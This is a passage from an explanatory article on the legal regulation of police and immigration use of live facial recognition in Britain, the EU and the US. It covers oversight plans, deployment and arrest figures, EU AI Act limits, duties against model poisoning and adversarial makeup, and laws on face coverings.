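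The Home Office says that in extreme cases the watchdog could take enforcement action, and a court might then issue an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. This is weaker than the power to pause deployments that some news reports described. If the final law follows the Home Office's description, the watchdog will have to persuade a judge, and the cameras may keep running while it does.

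The phrase "could be present" may not limit the police much either. In a city the size of London, officers could say that someone on a long watchlist could be present at almost any location. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that twelve civil society groups want a stricter rule, which would require police to justify in detail why each person on the list will be at the chosen location, show that other ways of finding that person have failed, and get permission for each deployment from a judge or another independent authority.

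Supporters of a new law also have doubts about the plan. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, welcomed it in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked what tests of necessity and proportionality the law would contain, who would set the technical standards, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, supports responsible police use in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) and insists that data protection law stay central. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them, and wants the expansion to stop until the safeguards exist.

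The law will form part of the Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. The government's announcement contains no requirement about missed matches or tampering. The code of practice could still cover either, since nobody has yet written the technical standards.

### How much the police use it, and what they find

By June 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition. The Independent's *Shabana Mahmood defends rollout of live facial recognition to all police forces* reports a January plan to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50. The increase given in the November announcement is threefold, with no explanation of the difference.

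London is also moving from vans to cameras on lampposts. According to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, the Met planned to put them in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, after a six-month trial in Croydon. The article reports more than 2,000 arrests from live facial recognition since the start of 2024. The table compares the Croydon trial with the figures that Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* gives for two smaller forces. The last column is a simple division.

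| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | more than 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 deployments in a year | 406,001 | 26 | about 15,600 |
| Suffolk, three operations in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | about 20,600 |

These ratios depend on the place, the watchlist and the software, and the same person may pass a camera many times. Two of Suffolk's four arrests came during a deployment in which the system raised no alert, so the cameras can't have led to them. In Croydon, overall crime fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, but the Home Office gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so it's unclear how much of the fall the cameras caused.

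The Met draws up each watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment and deletes it afterwards. This protects the people on it, but leaves little time to test every name with a second photograph. A permanent list would be easier to test. LBC's *UK to roll out facial recognition cameras in fresh crackdown* quotes a senior Met officer who wants forces to share watchlists, so that cameras outside a football match in London could also look for people wanted in Manchester. But sharing would make the lists longer, which would produce more false matches, and a fault in a shared list could cause every force using it to miss the same person.

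### Cameras for immigration enforcement

Immigration officers have begun to use the same technology on a different legal basis. The Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate* relies on powers that the department considers implicit in the Immigration Act 1971. Its *IE Facial Recognition Policy* limited the first deployments to ports, where officers looked for people who had returned in breach of a deportation order or were wanted for an immigration crime.

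The trials took place at Holyhead, a ferry port in north Wales, between November 2025 and February 2026. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* reports that the cameras recorded 10,264 faces and produced two correct alerts, with watchlists of 1,942 to 6,535 entries. These records don't show whether other people on the lists walked by unrecognised.

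Guidance from October 2026 goes much further. Eastern Eye's *UK immigration crackdown* explains that officers could use cameras at transport hubs and large public events to look for people who have overstayed a visa or entered without permission. Some of these are civil breaches, not crimes. The Home Office argues that finding people this way would reduce repeated visits to homes and workplaces. The guidance excludes children from watchlists. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that it also includes watchlist safeguards and accuracy thresholds.

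For the Holyhead trials, the Home Office wanted fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports*. At a station with 100,000 people passing through a day, a system could meet that target and still raise nearly 100 false alerts daily.

Oversight of this work is uncertain. The Home Office names the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner as one of the outside bodies that will check it. But Webster, the commissioner, told the news organisation Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him about the policy and that immigration use falls outside his remit.

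The Home Office also searches its own galleries of passport and immigration photographs, under rules it published for its staff in August (Home Office, 2026). Unlike custody records, these galleries may hold pictures that the subjects supplied.

### The European Union's limits on live identification

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has forbidden police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in a serious crime on a fixed list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

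Even then, the system may only confirm the identity of someone the police are specifically looking for. A court or an independent authority has to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may start at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if it is refused. Police can rely on these exceptions only in countries that have passed a law permitting such use.

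Suppose the woman from the earlier example is wanted for shoplifting. London police could look for her with a live camera at a crime hotspot if she met the criteria for the watchlist. Police in Paris or Berlin could not, because shoplifting isn't on the list of crimes that permit such a search. If she were wanted for armed robbery, they could search for her if a judge approved and a national law allowed it.

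The ban doesn't cover border control areas, passport checks that compare a traveller with one document, or searches that use recorded images. The Act will generally require police to get approval within 48 hours when they use recorded images to search for a particular suspect, but not when they first try to identify an unknown one. This rule is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which an amending law has postponed from August 2026 to December 2027.

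### American federal and state rules

In the United States, the agencies that use facial recognition set most of the federal limits on it. Since December 2025, a Customs and Border Protection rule has allowed officers to photograph nearly all foreign nationals when they enter and leave the country, and to compare the pictures with stored ones. US citizens may ask for a manual check of their documents instead. At airport security checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration lets travellers decline the photograph and show identification to an officer.

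No federal statute appears to set comparable limits on face searches by immigration officers inside the country, such as those made with the Mobile Fortify phone app. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test and monitor AI systems whose results seriously affect people's rights or safety, but agencies can grant themselves waivers, and national security systems are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security issued a directive on face recognition in 2023, but it is unclear how far that still constrains officers.

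State laws bind state and local police, not federal agents. Maine forbids most government use of facial recognition, with exceptions for serious crimes. In Washington State, police generally need a warrant to identify people in real time or to track them. Maryland restricts searches to certain crimes and bars live identification. Illinois has a strict biometric privacy law, but it applies to private companies.

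Virginia's 2022 law is unusual because it limits misses. Local police may use only software that has found the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test. This excludes poor products, but it wouldn't reveal that a system had been made to miss one particular person, because one extra miss barely changes the overall rate. NIST also tests the version that the vendor submits, and an attacker may have changed the software by the time the police run it.

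### Who has to protect the system from manipulation?

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to naming the attacks in this field. Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to make them resilient to outsiders' attempts to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, the companies must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model poisoning" (tampering with pre-trained components).

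Under the article, weight surgery on a public model that a vendor later adapts would count as model poisoning, and optimised makeup would be an adversarial example. It's less clear how the article treats an insider, because its general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties". It sets no numerical level of resilience, so a supplier could comply by taking reasonable precautions and still deliver a product that a new kind of makeup defeats.

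Two other parts of the Act show that lawmakers were thinking mainly of false matches. Two people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though countries can waive this for police and border agencies. Suppliers must also build systems to log the input images that led to a match. Neither duty helps an investigator find a person the system missed, because both apply only when the system reports a match.

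The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for biometrics don't cover systems that only check whether travellers match their own passports. As first adopted, the Act gave older systems already in public use until August 2030 to comply. Britain isn't bound by the Act, although a vendor that sells the same product in Britain and the EU may apply the same protections in both.

Section 66 of the Data Protection Act 2018 already requires British police to secure the personal data they process. For automated systems, they must also assess the risks, then take steps to prevent unauthorised interference and keep the systems working properly. Editing a watchlist model without permission would count as such interference, but the section does not specify how to check a model.

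More detailed advice exists, but none of it is compulsory in itself.

| Document | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples | Binding on suppliers of high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 66 | Interference with systems that process personal data | Binding on police now |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) | Security from design to disposal, including the supply chain | Voluntary |
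| NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) | Names and categories for attacks and defences | Advisory |
| ISO/IEC 30107 | Detection and testing of masks, photographs and other artefacts | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |

The British code would help against a tampered public model. Under the code, developers should document where their data and models come from and publish hashes of the components they share, though a hash can't show that the original file was free of tampering.

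NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. It distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers for a few chosen inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which depends on a trigger. Hiding one person without a trigger is closer to targeted poisoning. NIST uses "evasion" for any adversarial example presented to a finished model, so the term covers impersonation as well as avoiding recognition.

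The testing part of ISO/IEC 30107 has separate error rates for people who try to pass as someone else and people who try to hide their own identity. A police force could therefore require a vendor by contract to report how often its system fails to recognise disguised people. The standard sets no pass mark, and it covers only what a person presents to the camera, so a system with altered weights could still do well in the test.

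### What official tests and audits look for

None of the official tests and audits described so far reports checking whether a system had been made to miss a particular person. The National Physical Laboratory measures ordinary miss rates and differences between demographic groups. The ICO audited five police forces and published its findings and 107 recommendations in August 2026. It found that the forces complied better with data protection law in live searches than in retrospective ones, and raised concerns about demographic differences in the software behind the Police National Database.

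This emphasis is understandable because false matches harm people who can complain. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police, which had also compared the images visually, later acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology might have contributed.

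The twelve civil society groups, which are critical of the police, want forces to publish similar information: matches, arrests, convictions, wrongful identifications and demographic results. They also want the new regulator to set scientific requirements for accuracy and to audit police systems in depth. An auditor with those powers could test for targeted misses without any change to the law, but only if someone asked for that test.

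Washington State shows how a law could make such tests possible. Agencies there must require their suppliers to let independent testers check the software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. The same access would let a tester use a second photograph of each person on a watchlist to search for them, if the agency shared the pictures.

### Is evasion a crime or a form of privacy?

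Ministers and police defend facial recognition by pointing to the people it helps them find. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, argues that there is "no true liberty" for people too afraid of crime to leave their homes. Her department's strongest example is the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or registration rules. No officer could remember that many faces in such a large crowd. These offenders have good reason to avoid recognition, and they also benefit from a technique that protects everyone from it.

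Big Brother Watch objects that a live camera treats each passer-by as a suspect, who in effect has to prove that they are not the person the police want. In Hampshire, cameras scanned more than 15,000 faces for each arrest. The government likes to compare facial recognition to fingerprinting and DNA. The group argues that if it is as powerful as they are, facial data should have legal protection at least as strong, yet police collect it from people they don't suspect of anything. On this view, someone who hides their face from the camera is refusing a search that the police had no particular reason to make.

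The police can reply that their systems immediately delete the biometric data of unmatched people. This is a good answer to the fear of a permanent record, but a weaker one to Carlo's complaint that scanning may deter people from attending protests. Someone on the way to a protest must trust that the data is deleted and that they won't be the next false match. The High Court accepted that the cameras may affect freedom of expression and assembly, but found the Met's assessments an adequate safeguard.

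Opinion polls don't resolve the matter. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, says that about 80% of Londoners support facial recognition. In a survey by Face Int, a company that sells the technology, 66% of Londoners called it a step towards a surveillance society, and many people may hold both views.

Researchers who publish evasion tools usually present them as protection for the public. Borsukiewicz and colleagues designed their face paint for people at protests and parades, and Shan's team built Fawkes against companies that collect photographs without consent. Their argument is strongest where collecting the photographs is illegal. The AI Act bans facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately scraping the internet, so a European who alters their photographs is resisting a practice that the law forbids but may not prevent.

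The privacy argument covers painting one's face, which changes only what a camera can learn about that person, but not tampering with the system. Secretly editing a model's weights removes a check that others rely on and protects only the privacy of the person the editor has chosen. In Britain, breaking into a computer to do this would be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, with a maximum sentence of ten years for impairing a computer's operation. Uploading a tampered model for others to download is harder to classify, because the developers who install it do so willingly.

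That leaves a disagreement about paint, makeup and clothing, since any that hide a protester from facial recognition would also hide a fugitive. The police also have to consider simpler methods that need no adversarial pattern, such as an offender sending someone else past the camera. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance raises the possibility that people may be exploited "to lower the risk of LFR detection", and tells forces to assess who is particularly susceptible.

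### Covering one's face near a camera

Britain has no general ban on covering the face in public, and avoiding a facial recognition camera isn't an offence in itself. Under the Home Office's policy for immigration officers, avoiding the area the cameras cover does not alone justify enforcement. Covering the face or avoiding the cameras can still attract attention. During a Metropolitan Police trial in Romford in 2019, officers stopped a man who had covered his face, photographed him anyway and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after he objected.

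Police can sometimes order people to uncover their faces. Under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a senior officer who expects offences in an area can authorise this for up to 24 hours. Uniformed officers may then require people to remove any item they appear to be wearing mainly to conceal their identity. Anyone who refuses risks a fine or up to a month in prison. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill proposed a further offence of concealing one's identity at a protest in an area that police have designated, with defences for health, religion and work.

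Other places are stricter. Since 2011, France has banned wearing clothing designed to hide the face in public, with a fine of up to €150 and exceptions for reasons such as health, work and festivals. In Virginia, an adult who wears a mask or hood that hides a substantial part of the face, intending to conceal their identity, commits a felony unless an exception applies.

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for coverings that hide a face from other people. Makeup in everyday colours leaves the whole face visible, so it would probably fall outside the French and Virginian bans even if the wearer applied it to defeat a camera. The British power to remove an "item" is also hard to apply to something painted on the skin. Germany's federal law on public assemblies is broader, forbidding participants to appear in a get-up that is suited to preventing identification and intended to do so. A court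 could well apply those words to face paint.
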